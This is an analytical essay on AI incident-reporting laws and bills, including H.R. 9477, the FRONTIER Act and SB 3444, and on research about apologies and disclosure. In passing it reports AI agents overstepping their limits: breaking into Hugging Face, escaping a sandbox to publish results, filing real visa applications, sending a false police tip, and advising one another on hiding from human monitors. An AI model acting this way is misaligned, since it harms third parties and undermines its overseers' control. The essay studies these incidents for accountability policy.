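If the law already requires companies to report incidents, a legislature may see no reason to reward them for doing so. Legal protections can take evidence away from injured people, and the state could demand the information without offering protection. A reporting duty also treats companies more equally. Arnold and Llerena observe that under voluntary reporting, companies that disclose face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. A candid company is less likely to stand out if every company must report.

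The usual reply is that a legal duty to report makes developers file reports but does not ensure that the reports are candid. The state laws are good evidence for this, because a developer can comply without explaining anything. OpenAI's email to Australia about the Medicare breach left out why the agent broke in, but a similar message would probably meet California's content requirements if the incident qualified. OpenAI's public post about Hugging Face, which no state reporting law clearly required, disclosed much more, including answers to some of the questions Arnold and Llerena had raised in July, such as whether there had been earlier warnings and how well the company's monitoring had worked.

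Developers may not report incidents even when the law requires it if the penalty for silence is small. Suppose a developer expects that reporting an incident will add $5 million to what it pays in lawsuits. If it stays silent and gets caught, it pays the same $5 million plus a $1 million fine. Silence is then cheaper on average unless the developer expects at least an 83 percent chance of getting caught. With the $3 million fine for a later violation in New York or Illinois, that threshold falls to about 63 percent. This calculation leaves out the damage a cover-up can do to a company's reputation, which might easily exceed the fine. Still, a company worried about a large lawsuit seems to have limited reason to fear these penalties.

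Developers that fail to report incidents may become more likely to get caught. Employees in California and Illinois can report violations with some protection, and Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors starting in 2028. The audits cover the developer's safety framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but they don't directly check whether the developer filed every required report.

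Governments could also demand better reports. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence for later policy, and say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena propose letting agencies add reporting requirements and investigate, and letting companies send a brief notice first and a fuller account once they have dealt with the incident. Regulators can also ask for causes directly, as the EU does by requesting a root cause analysis.

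Making sure that the answers are complete is harder. An agency can tell when a form has no date on it, but not when a company has left out an engineer's ignored warning. Even California's subpoena produced little new information from OpenAI, according to the state's complaint. So the argument that a duty to report makes protection unnecessary is strongest for basic facts that outsiders can check, and weakest for explanations of why an incident happened, which often only the developer can supply. These laws provide no evidence on whether protection would produce those explanations, because none of them offers protection in court.

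On November 18, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), a state report recommended expanding incident reporting, letting the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, and letting it cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. These recommendations are not yet law. If the legislature adopts them without restricting how reports can be used, a developer deciding how much to disclose would have to consider the risk of a shutdown as well as a fine or a lawsuit.

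## Bills that would shield AI developers who report

State laws keep AI incident reports confidential but do little else to protect the companies that file them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477, would protect them much more. It would require developers to report dangerous behavior by their models to the Department of Commerce, and would prevent most uses of those reports against them. The reports would be confidential, privileged and inadmissible as evidence, and the bill would also restrict how they could be used. It wouldn't give developers immunity, so they could still be liable for any harm the incident caused.

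Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on June 25, 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. His office argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the United States has had no clear, formal way to learn when an advanced AI system goes wrong. Moran called the bill an early-warning mechanism for policymakers, according to a Reuters report relayed by the news site PYMNTS. The bill therefore mainly informs the government and does much less for injured people, other developers and the public.

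### What developers would have to report

Commerce would have 180 days after the bill became law to decide which models and developers it covers. A covered developer would then have seven days to report once it knows, or reasonably believes, that one of these things has happened:

- a model appears to be trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission;
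- someone steals a model's weights or makes a credible attempt to, or the model tries to copy them out itself;
- a model shows abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons;
- a model shows, without prompting, that it can greatly speed up AI research in ways that could threaten security;
- one of these events nearly happens, and only luck prevents it.

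The bill doesn't require that anyone be hurt, so it would cover many events that fall below California's threshold. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify if Commerce had designated the models involved. The bill exempts behavior in tests only if a test designed to produce the behavior was its sole cause, the model is not in production use, and the behavior doesn't suggest the model would act similarly once deployed. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, so the exception would be hard to apply to a break-in at a real company. The German wiki would also be hard to exclude, because the agents there advised one another on hiding from human monitors.

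The near-miss clause covers only some near misses. Suppose an agent tries a stolen password on a hospital network and fails because the hospital happened to change the password that morning. The developer would have to report this if a successful break-in would have seriously endangered the public. If the developer's own monitoring had stopped the agent, the clause would not apply, though the attempt might still count as reportable behavior. Other developers could learn from both cases, including which safeguard worked in the second.

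Federal agencies have adopted a broader definition for voluntary reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in October. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and compromises the limits its operator set. A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident, whether or not luck prevented the incident.

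The difference matters for a case Anthropic disclosed the same month. One of its models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and eventually filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer thinks this looks much like a control incident under the guidance. Under H.R. 9477, however, Anthropic could argue that the incident wasn't reportable because the model had neither broken into anything nor tried to evade oversight.

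The bill would require more detail in reports than state laws do. Developers would have to report any known cause, such as a safeguard failure or system vulnerability, and send updates as they learned more. The bill doesn't specifically require them to report earlier warnings or their own mistakes, but Commerce could add those requirements.

The seven-day deadline would do little about incidents that a developer fails to notice. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay. Under H.R. 9477, the seven days would have started only when Anthropic detected the tip. The company would then have had to notify Commerce but not the police, because the bill doesn't require anyone to tell the victim of an incident.

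### Four protections and their limits

The bill protects reports through several separate clauses.

| Clause | Effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure exemption | The public cannot obtain the information through federal, state or local records laws | Commerce must inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of urgent reports |
| No waiver | A developer can give Commerce trade secrets or its lawyers' work without losing the legal protection they already have | A document that was never privileged does not become so |
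| Bar on use in proceedings | Nobody can obtain the report in discovery or use it in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it | The bar does not cover cases against anyone else |
| Bar on regulatory use | No federal, state or local government may use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it | Agencies may still use it to deal with risks to national security or public safety |

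The safety exception in the last row is broad. An agency could use a report "to respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety, and the bill doesn't require the risk to be urgent. Commerce could clearly warn hospitals that a model was attacking their networks. It is less clear whether an agency with the power to take a model offline could use the report to do so. A shutdown would regulate the developer, but it would also prevent a risk, and the exception overrides the bill's restrictions. A developer worried mainly about a shutdown would get little reassurance from this clause.

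Commerce could also use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself. It could fine a developer up to $2 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. A developer that reported 30 days late could therefore owe up to $60 million. If reporting added $5 million to the developer's legal costs, not reporting would cost less on average only if the chance of getting caught was below about 8 percent, compared with 83 percent under California's $1 million maximum. Commerce could choose a much smaller fine, but the potential penalty may encourage reporting at least as much as the shield does.

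The shield applies to proceedings against the developer that submitted the report, so it would not clearly protect an engineer whom the report blames or an executive whom shareholders sue. Engineers who know this may be less candid with the colleagues writing the report. Hospital staff have somewhat more protection, because the patient safety privilege also covers disciplinary hearings and comes with a ban on retaliation for reporting.

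The shield may also protect a developer that lies. Deliberately deceiving a federal agency is ordinarily a crime, but prosecutors would struggle to prove it without the report, and the bill bars the report from criminal cases against the developer. The bill's enforcement exception covers only its own requirements, so Commerce could fine the company for a false report, but a criminal prosecution for the same lie might fail if the bill is read literally. Congress could fix this by adding an exception for prosecutions over false reports.

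H.R. 9477 would leave another gap because it would keep the state reporting duties in place. A developer might have to describe the same incident to both Commerce and California, but the federal shield would cover only what it submits to Commerce. The injured company could demand a copy of the California filing.

### What an injured company could still prove

Suppose an engineer at an AI company warns in a chat message in May that a credential is exposed. Nobody fixes the problem, and in July the company's AI agent uses the credential to enter another firm's network and deletes files worth $3 million. The company tells Commerce, "Our agent entered the system because we left a credential exposed. An engineer had warned us in May." The other firm sues for negligence.

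| Evidence | Could the injured firm use it? |
|---|---|
| The report to Commerce, and drafts written only to prepare it | No, and it could not obtain them in discovery |
| The engineer's message from May | Yes, because it existed before the report |
| Server logs from either company | Yes |
| The engineer's testimony about the credential | Yes, though probably not about what the company told Commerce |
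| An internal review written to help fix the problem | Probably, unless another privilege covers it |
| A blog post or a letter to the firm containing the same two sentences | Yes, as the developer's own statement |

The firm could still prove its whole case. It could use the logs to show how the agent got in, the May message to show that the developer knew about the danger, and its own records to show what it lost. The bill expressly preserves liability that a plaintiff can establish with information obtained independently of the report.

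However, the firm would have to find the May message without knowing it existed. If the bill only made the report inadmissible, the firm could read it and then ask for the message by date. A large company with good lawyers would probably ask for all messages about the credential anyway. The volunteers who run a small website might never reach the point of requesting messages, and the bill gives them no other way to learn what happened.

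The word "independently" could also cause disputes. Suppose a state attorney general reads the report, learns about the warning and subpoenas the May message. The message is an ordinary business record, but the state knew to look for it only because of the report. The bill bars governments from using submitted information to bring an enforcement action, which suggests that the developer could object. But it doesn't directly address whether governments can use evidence they found through a report. The FAA's promise to pilots is clearer, because it covers anything derived from their reports.

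The bill's protection would depend on where the information came from. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the bill would keep the state from using the company's count of more than 80 losses of control if the state got it from a report to Commerce. But OpenAI gave the count to the attorney general's office, so the state could still use it.

Of the items in the table, the internal review matters most for learning from incidents. The bill protects only material created "for the sole purpose of preparing or submitting such a report". A review that engineers also use to repair the system has a second purpose, so a cautious lawyer might have the company write a candid report for Commerce but discourage its engineers from writing down the same analysis for themselves.

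### Cybersecurity laws with similar protections

Much of the proposed protection resembles two US laws on sharing information about cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address it came from, with the government and one another. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in areas such as energy and health care to report major attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

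The 2015 law exempts shared information from public records laws, preserves any existing privilege and limits how governments can use the information to regulate the company that shared it. It also protects companies from lawsuits over the act of sharing. H.R. 9477 contains versions of the first three protections.

H.R. 9477's bar on evidence is closer to the 2022 law, which keeps a report and anything created solely for "preparing, drafting, or submitting" it out of discovery and evidence. The bill uses almost the same words. The 2022 law also expressly prohibits companies from using this rule to block discovery of other documents. H.R. 9477 has no equally clear sentence, so a developer would have more room to argue that records such as the internal review are protected too.

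Limiting how reports can be used is also harder to justify under H.R. 9477 than under the two cybersecurity laws. Companies that share information under those laws are usually victims of a crime, while an AI developer filing under H.R. 9477 may have caused the harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Neither law provides good evidence that legal protection makes companies more candid. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that sharing of attack indicators through the government's automated system fell 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. The protections did not change during that time, so other things caused the decline, including one federal agency's decision to stop contributing. Companies might have shared even less without the protections, but the protections were not enough on their own to sustain sharing.

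The information shared under the 2015 law also reveals little about the company sharing it. An attacker's internet address can help another company block the same attack, but it doesn't show why the first company's defenses failed. Even a large increase in this kind of sharing would be weak evidence that a shield would lead AI developers to admit their mistakes.

Congress has made the 2015 law's protections hard to rely on. It let the law lapse on October 1, 2025, revived it about six weeks later, and then extended it only to September 30, 2026. The lapse is a poor test of whether companies share less without protection, because it was short and coincided with a government shutdown. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that one AI proposal in Congress would extend the law through fiscal 2035.

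There is even less evidence about the effects of the 2022 law. Its reporting duty begins only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's final rules take effect. The agency proposed rules in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline to finish them. Companies therefore filed no mandatory reports in the law's first four years, so researchers could not study whether its legal protections made such reports more candid.

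### How lawyers limit what companies learn from breaches

There is better evidence that fear of discovery suppresses useful records. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, a 2023 study by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than 60 interviews with people who deal with cyberattacks, including lawyers, insurers and the forensic investigators who work out how an attacker got in.

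After a breach, a company's lawyers often hire the forensic investigators. This helps them argue that the investigation is privileged because it is part of their legal advice or preparation for a lawsuit. But the argument can fail. After a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, a court ordered the bank to give plaintiffs a report by the security firm Mandiant. Capital One had been paying Mandiant for similar work before the breach and would probably have commissioned such a report even without the threat of a lawsuit. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

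According to the interviews, lawyers try to avoid that result by restricting direct contact between the investigators and the company's technical staff, telling investigators not to recommend security improvements, and limiting who inside the company can read the findings. Many refuse to give written findings to insurers, regulators or the police, and some tell the investigators not to write a final report.

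Each of these steps makes it harder to prevent the next breach. An engineer who cannot read the findings may repair the wrong weakness. An insurer that never sees them cannot tell which precautions work, so it struggles to reward the companies that take them. If investigators write nothing down, the company may lose what they learned when they leave.

This supports McGregor's argument more directly than his own experience with AI companies does, because many people on different sides of the process describe lawyers preventing written records. But interviews can show that a practice exists and how it works, not how many breaches it causes. The study is also about cyberattacks, and AI developers may behave differently. OpenAI, for example, published a detailed account of the Hugging Face breach despite the obvious legal risk.

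Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods would extend privilege to materials produced in responding to a breach, whether or not a lawyer was involved, so that companies would have less reason to run the investigation through lawyers. In return, companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Plaintiffs and regulators would get the facts they need to hold a company accountable, and engineers could discuss the causes openly.

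H.R. 9477 would adopt only part of this idea. Its no-waiver clause would remove one reason for withholding findings from the Commerce Department, but not from other agencies. The bill would require a report that covers an incident's causes but would keep that report from injured people. It would not protect ordinary engineering reviews, which lawyers now discourage. The patient safety privilege goes further because it can cover a hospital's own root cause analysis. Extending H.R. 9477 to internal reviews might help developers learn more from incidents, but Congress would then need another way to give plaintiffs the underlying facts.

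### Immunity for the harm itself

Two other bills would excuse companies from liability for harm in return for publishing documents. They would give companies more protection than H.R. 9477 would, but for a different kind of disclosure.

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers AI that professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use in their work. Suppose a doctor relies on an AI system that overlooks a tumor. If the developer had met the bill's conditions, the patient could still sue the doctor but not the developer. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a description of the model, including how it was trained and tested and where it performs badly, along with the instructions that shape its behavior. The immunity would not cover fraud, recklessness or willful misconduct.

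Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, argues that professionals need this information to use AI responsibly and that developers need predictable rules. Doctors might well make better decisions if they knew that a system often missed small tumors. One of the bill's requirements also resembles incident reporting. A developer would have to update its documents within 30 days of discovering a significant new way the model can fail, or risk losing the immunity.

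The strongest objection to the bill is that a patient could lose a claim against the company best placed to fix the system. If the doctor used the AI as directed, had no way to test it, and acted reasonably, the patient might recover nothing from anyone. A developer could also decline the legal protection and keep its documents secret, so the bill would not guarantee transparency from the companies with the most to hide.

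Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its safety plans and reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. If a model helped someone make a weapon that killed 150 people, the victims' families could not recover damages from a developer that met these conditions, even if it had been careless.

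OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that it would reduce serious risks while keeping advanced AI available to people and businesses, and would help keep rules consistent across states. Anthropic opposed the bill because it would relieve companies of accountability for the harm they cause.

Anthropic has the better argument if the aim is candid incident reports. Under SB 3444, a developer could qualify for immunity with documents it published long before a disaster, and it would not have to explain the causes afterward. The bill would also not protect OpenAI in a case like the Hugging Face incident, which was far too small to be covered.

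Guerrero and Innes found higher toxic emissions under state immunity laws, which is also a reason for caution. Factories are a loose analogy for AI developers, but those laws required companies to report the violation. SB 3444 would remove more of the legal consequences of carelessness and require developers to disclose less about it.

SB 3444 will expire if Illinois lawmakers do not pass it before their two-year session ends in January 2027. It is separate from SB 315, the reporting law that the state adopted in July.

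### Other federal bills and their prospects

The other main proposals in Congress would collect incident reports but give developers little protection. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a broad AI bill, to get feedback before introducing it (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

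The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office describes a requirement to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The summary lists no rule against using those reports in court or to punish the developer. The draft would bar retaliation against employees who report violations of federal AI law, and would make outside auditors immune from claims over harm caused by the models they audit. It would also extend the 2015 cybersecurity law.

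In July, the two representatives turned the draft's core into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would shorten the usual deadline to 72 hours and remove some of the thresholds that limit state reporting. A developer would have to report any theft of a model's weights and any "loss of control", even if nobody was hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but the Hugging Face breach seems to be a clear example.

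The FRONTIER Act protects auditors much more carefully than it protects developers. Licensed auditors would be immune from suits over catastrophic harm unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Their reports would also be exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act. The bill does not exempt incident reports, though it requires Commerce to accept them confidentially and limit access to staff who need to see them. Commerce might still be able to withhold parts of a report as confidential business information.

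State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports, and the bill doesn't stop them from using what they read. Bonta, for example, could get OpenAI's next report directly from Commerce and cite it in a lawsuit. The bill would also bar states from enforcing many of their own reporting requirements for AI developers. Companies would have one main reporting duty instead of several, but would lose the clear exemption from public records laws that the states now provide.

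Developers would also have reason to be cautious under the FRONTIER Act, because Commerce could use a developer's own report to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That is a sensible use of a warning, and H.R. 9477's safety exception might allow something similar. But a company that expects to lose the use of its best model may describe an incident in the mildest accurate terms.

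H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would rely on voluntary reports. House Science Committee Republicans say it would direct NIST to set up a program and a national database for AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws. According to an automated summary of an early version by Quiver Quantitative, a financial data company, the bill would not require reports or impose penalties, and NIST would have to consider how to share or publish the flaws it received. Neither description mentions legal protection for people who report. Because people could decline to report without penalty, any lack of protection may matter more here than under a mandatory law.

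| Proposal | Developer's reporting duty | Protection for the developer's report | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9477 | Within 7 days | Inadmissibility, privilege, use restriction, confidentiality | Introduced June 25; no recorded vote |
| Great American AI Act draft | Within 15 days | None listed in the sponsors' summary | Released for comment June 4 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Within 72 hours | Limited confidentiality | Sent to committee July 23 |
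| H.R. 9333 | Voluntary | None listed in the summaries | Cleared committee 29 to 0 |

H.R. 9333 has gone furthest, perhaps because it requires the least of companies. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* shows that two California Democrats cosponsored Moran's bill in August, giving it some support from both parties, but from far fewer members.

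The federal bills, including the RISE Act, will expire if they do not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it would have to start over in committee.

Hoefer reports that in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The guidance also calls for root cause analyses and tamper-resistant logs, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as an engineer. The White House would need Congress to give these records the kind of privilege that H.R. 9477 proposes.

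## What disclosure and secrecy do to trust

Under H.R. 9477, a developer's most candid account of an incident would go to the Commerce Department and stay out of public view. That might give the government better information while making people more suspicious of the company. "Trust" can mean that an injured person is willing to settle with a company or keep using its services, that the public believes the company is honest, or that a regulator or business partner relies on its reports without checking every detail. A company can gain one kind of trust and lose another, so evidence about injured patients, for example, doesn't show what the public will think.

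### Full and partial apologies

*Apologies and Settlement* (Robbennolt, 2009) summarizes experiments on how apologies affect an injured person's willingness to settle. In one, 145 university staff members imagined that an acquaintance riding a bicycle too fast had hit them, leaving them with a broken arm that needed surgery. The cyclist offered to cover their out-of-pocket costs. Participants received no apology, a partial apology that expressed sympathy, or a full apology in which the cyclist also accepted all the blame.

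| Response to the same offer | No apology | Partial apology | Full apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would accept | 52% | 35% | 73% |
| Would reject | 43% | 25% | 13 to 14% |
| Unsure | 5% | 40% | 13 to 14% |

The partial apology mostly made people unsure. The full apology also changed what they thought of the cyclist. They rated the chance that the cyclist would be careful in future at 4.18 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.50 when there was no apology, and they expected less damage to the relationship.

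These percentages are imprecise because they come from only about 20 people per group. The full apology's effect on accepting the offer rather than rejecting it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second experiment, with 361 participants, varied how badly the person was hurt and how clearly the cyclist was at fault. Full apologies again improved people's opinion of the cyclist, but the severity of the injury had a significant effect on whether people would settle and full apologies did not.

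The second experiment also found that a partial apology, which offers only sympathy, can backfire. When the cyclist was clearly at fault, people thought a cyclist who partially apologized was less likely to be careful in future than one who didn't apologize at all. People responded better to partial apologies when the injury was minor or the fault was unclear. A developer whose logs show that it left a credential exposed would probably gain little by saying only that it regrets the disruption.

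Apologies can also save the apologizer money. Illinois News Bureau reports that apologies generally reduced the financial demands of the more than 550 people Robbennolt surveyed. That makes settlement easier, but some injured people may accept less than a court would award them.

### When people know the apology is protected

Lee Taft criticized apology laws, arguing that an apology loses its moral weight once it carries no legal risk. Robbennolt's experiments tested whether injured people see it that way. Some participants learned from a neighbor who was a lawyer that a court could not use the cyclist's apology as evidence, while others learned that it could.

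Participants thought an unprotected apology was less likely than a protected one to be an attempt to avoid a lawsuit, but they rated the two as equally sincere and were about as likely to settle after either. *Apologies and Settlement* reports no evidence that ordinary people treat the two differently. *Apology Within a Moral Dialectic*, a reply to Robbennolt, called this kind of research long overdue because scholars who favored protection had relied largely on anecdotes.

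The result counts against Taft's prediction, but a study with groups this small could easily miss a modest effect. The participants also had no real injury or money at stake.

Lawyers reacted differently. When Robbennolt asked attorneys to imagine representing the injured pedestrian, plaintiffs' attorneys aimed for a somewhat higher settlement after a full apology, but only if they could use the apology in court. In two studies by other researchers, a full apology did not change the amount judges considered appropriate, though the defendants in those cases had already admitted responsibility. An apology law may therefore help a settlement mainly by removing the lawyer's reason to ask for more, even if the client doesn't care about the law.

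Robbennolt discusses another explanation for why protection made so little difference to injured people. They often respond well even to apologies that seem insincere, perhaps because others think less of someone who rejects an apology. Onlookers don't face that pressure and are better at telling sincere apologies from insincere ones. If so, a legally protected apology could satisfy the company whose network an AI agent entered and still leave the public skeptical.

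### What patients said about hospital programs

Most injured patients want more than an apology. *A closer look at the role of apology in error disclosure* describes a survey of 1,500 health plan members in which 98.8 percent wanted to hear about an error as soon as someone discovered it. Nearly all also wanted to know what the hospital would do to prevent similar errors.

Kathleen Mazor, who led that survey, also ran an experiment that Robbennolt describes. Members of an insurance plan imagined that a medical error had injured them. Some had a doctor who explained little and took no responsibility. Others had a doctor who explained what had happened, apologized, took responsibility and described steps to prevent a recurrence. Those with the more open doctor trusted their doctor more, and fewer of them said they would change doctors or seek legal advice. The experiment cannot show which of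 the open doctor's actions mattered most, because they were all tested together.

For *Patients' experiences with communication-and-resolution programs after medical injury*, Moore, Bismark and Mello (2017) interviewed 30 patients and family members who had been through these programs at three hospitals, along with 10 staff members. AJMC's *Study Finds Patients Satisfied With Communication-and-Resolution Programs* (2017) reports that 18 of the 30 had a positive experience overall and continued to get care at the hospital. Only two thought the program was unfair.

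They were more critical of the details. Contact from risk management staff, whose job includes limiting the hospital's liability, made 19 of the 30 suspicious of the hospital's intentions. Of the 27 who received compensation, 16 were satisfied with it, and those who weren't tended to be unhappy with the hospital's communication too. Patients found it helpful to have their own lawyer present and to tell their story without interruption. Most never learned how the hospital planned to prevent a repeat.

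These patients were probably more satisfied than most. Nine-tenths of them received compensation, while most events in the Massachusetts programs did not qualify for it. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about patients whose hospital told them their care was acceptable. They also include no patients from hospitals without a program.

Still, the interviews fit Mello's explanation for the low number of lawsuits in Massachusetts, which is that hearing why an injury happened made patients less angry. According to Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology...*, malpractice claims often arise when patients think someone communicated poorly or tried to cover up negligence.

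### Companies that reveal their own failures first

What the public thinks of a company's failure may depend on who reveals it. Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when a person or company reveals its own wrongdoing before anyone else does. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) combined six experiments with 1,573 undergraduates in Canada and Spain. The students read about a politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation, or a doctor who had failed to care properly for a patient. Either the wrongdoer or someone else revealed what had happened.

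Confessing first helped only slightly. Its correlation with ratings of trustworthiness was 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so it accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in those ratings. The correlations were 0.09 for credibility and 0.08 for expertise.

In the main experiment, with 201 students, the politician's average trustworthiness rating was 3.76 out of 9 when a committee revealed the donation and 4.75 when he revealed it himself. It rose to about 5.7 when he also explained why he had come forward or how he had found the problem. Across all six experiments, these explanations made the wrongdoer seem a little more trustworthy and credible, but no more expert.

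Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues also cite a finding that confessions help more when they give specific details about the wrongdoing, which favors candid incident reports over bare notices. They cite another finding that people give more credit to a confession if nobody else was likely to discover the problem, so a developer might get little credit for announcing a breach that the victim has already made public.

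Experiments show that the benefit to a company of disclosing its own problems depends on the circumstances. In *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018), 273 Dutch participants read about a company in a crisis. When the company revealed the problem itself, participants trusted it more if it had a good reputation than if it had a bad one. Self-disclosure also worked better than exposure by others when a product had caused harm. However, at least one other experiment found no advantage in product cases and a clear advantage when the company had behaved immorally, so it is hard to predict in which kinds of AI incident self-disclosure would help.

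There is better evidence that reputation matters. *How to tell the crisis* (2025), which studied companies that disclosed their own legal violations, found that the effects of disclosure depended on the company's record of social responsibility. Toffel and Short found a similar pattern among environmental regulators, whose reliance on a company is easier to measure. The regulators inspected facilities less often after they disclosed violations, but only if the facilities had clean recent records. Companies with bad reputations may therefore gain the least from disclosure.

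People also discount a confession that looks like public relations. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), self-disclosure worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western cultures and concluded that self-disclosure may not work the same way everywhere.

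This research has one main limitation: it mostly compares confessing with being exposed by someone else, but a company that keeps quiet may never be exposed. Suppose people would rate the politician's trustworthiness at 6 if they never heard about the donation. Confessing would lower it to 4.75, and exposure would lower it to 3.76. Confessing would then protect his reputation better than silence only if the chance of exposure was above about 56 percent. The true threshold could be lower if people punish a cover-up more harshly than participants in the experiments did. Still, a company that cares only about its reputation might choose silence, even if confessing is always better than getting caught.

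### How people judge AI companies that admit incidents

There is little direct evidence on whether an AI company earns trust by admitting an incident. Much of the closest research is about apologies from the software. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) studied which kinds of apology people prefer from a chatbot that has made a mistake. When the chatbot had made something up, about 18 percent of responses expressed a loss of trust in it, compared with 9 percent for ordinary factual errors. These findings may not apply to developers, because a person can distrust a chatbot's answers and still believe that its developer is honest.

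Other research suggests that an AI company's admission could also hurt its competitors. De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, reports that people who see one AI system fail lose trust in others, and that they place more blame on companies that overstated what their AI could do. Companies also have ways other than candor to protect their reputations. Experimental evidence suggests that a company can limit the damage from a chatbot failure by blaming customers for misusing the technology, as long as it shows them empathy.

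Voluntary admissions by AI companies are rare. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined reports in the AI Incident Database that editors had labeled as responses from a developer or from an organization using its system. These made up 3.4 percent of the reports submitted since the labeling began, and many were actually reactions from other people. When companies did respond, they could hardly deny what had happened. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which looks at how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, argues that companies that disclose risks get little credit and may attract criticism, because disclosure is not yet normal.

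### Praise and criticism for OpenAI

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 allow a comparison between a problem the company disclosed voluntarily and one that outsiders revealed. In July, shortly before announcing its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI published a report about another incident, which involved an internal model trained to work for long periods without giving up. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, so that it could post its results on a public website. OpenAI took the model offline, added safeguards and then put it back into use.

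Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for publishing "one hell of a candid report". He also wrote that the company had not shared the report on its official account because it worried about seeming to promote itself. Not sharing it there was probably sensible, given the evidence that people discount confessions meant to persuade them.

But Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had not grasped how serious the problem was. The new safeguards mostly caught the model's attempts to break its rules and did not remove its tendency to try. One reader sarcastically thanked the company for pausing its "incredibly reckless and selfish adventure for a few minutes". The report made Mowshowitz trust OpenAI's honesty more, but it did little to convince him that its models were safe.

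In September, Reuters and outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. The reaction was mainly about the company's honesty. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment Meltdowns* noted that OpenAI's plan for a reporting framework seemed to confirm that it had known about the takeover well before the Reuters story. Gizmodo asked the company whether this was true and got no reply before publication. Representative Pat Ryan promised hearings if Democrats won the House in November, according to Nolan.

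Nolan reports that the wiki episode also made people doubt an earlier OpenAI disclosure, by reviving questions about the outside review of the Hugging Face breach. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared that review to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that groups such as METR depend on OpenAI for access and want to stay on good terms with it. These complaints are about whether anyone can rely on the company's reports, not whether a particular report is true.

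The contrast fits the research on stealing thunder, but it isn't a controlled test. The July model posted its own work on a public site, while the agents on the wiki filled someone else's website with advice on cheating. The wiki story broke after the Hugging Face attack, when people had more reason to be suspicious. It also came with an allegation that executives had told employees to keep quiet, which could have caused outrage by itself. The critics also differed, with a specialist newsletter in July and members of Congress in September. Nobody surveyed the same group of people before and after each disclosure. A controlled test would randomly assign people to read about the same incident from either OpenAI or a newspaper.

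### Do confidential reports look like secrecy?

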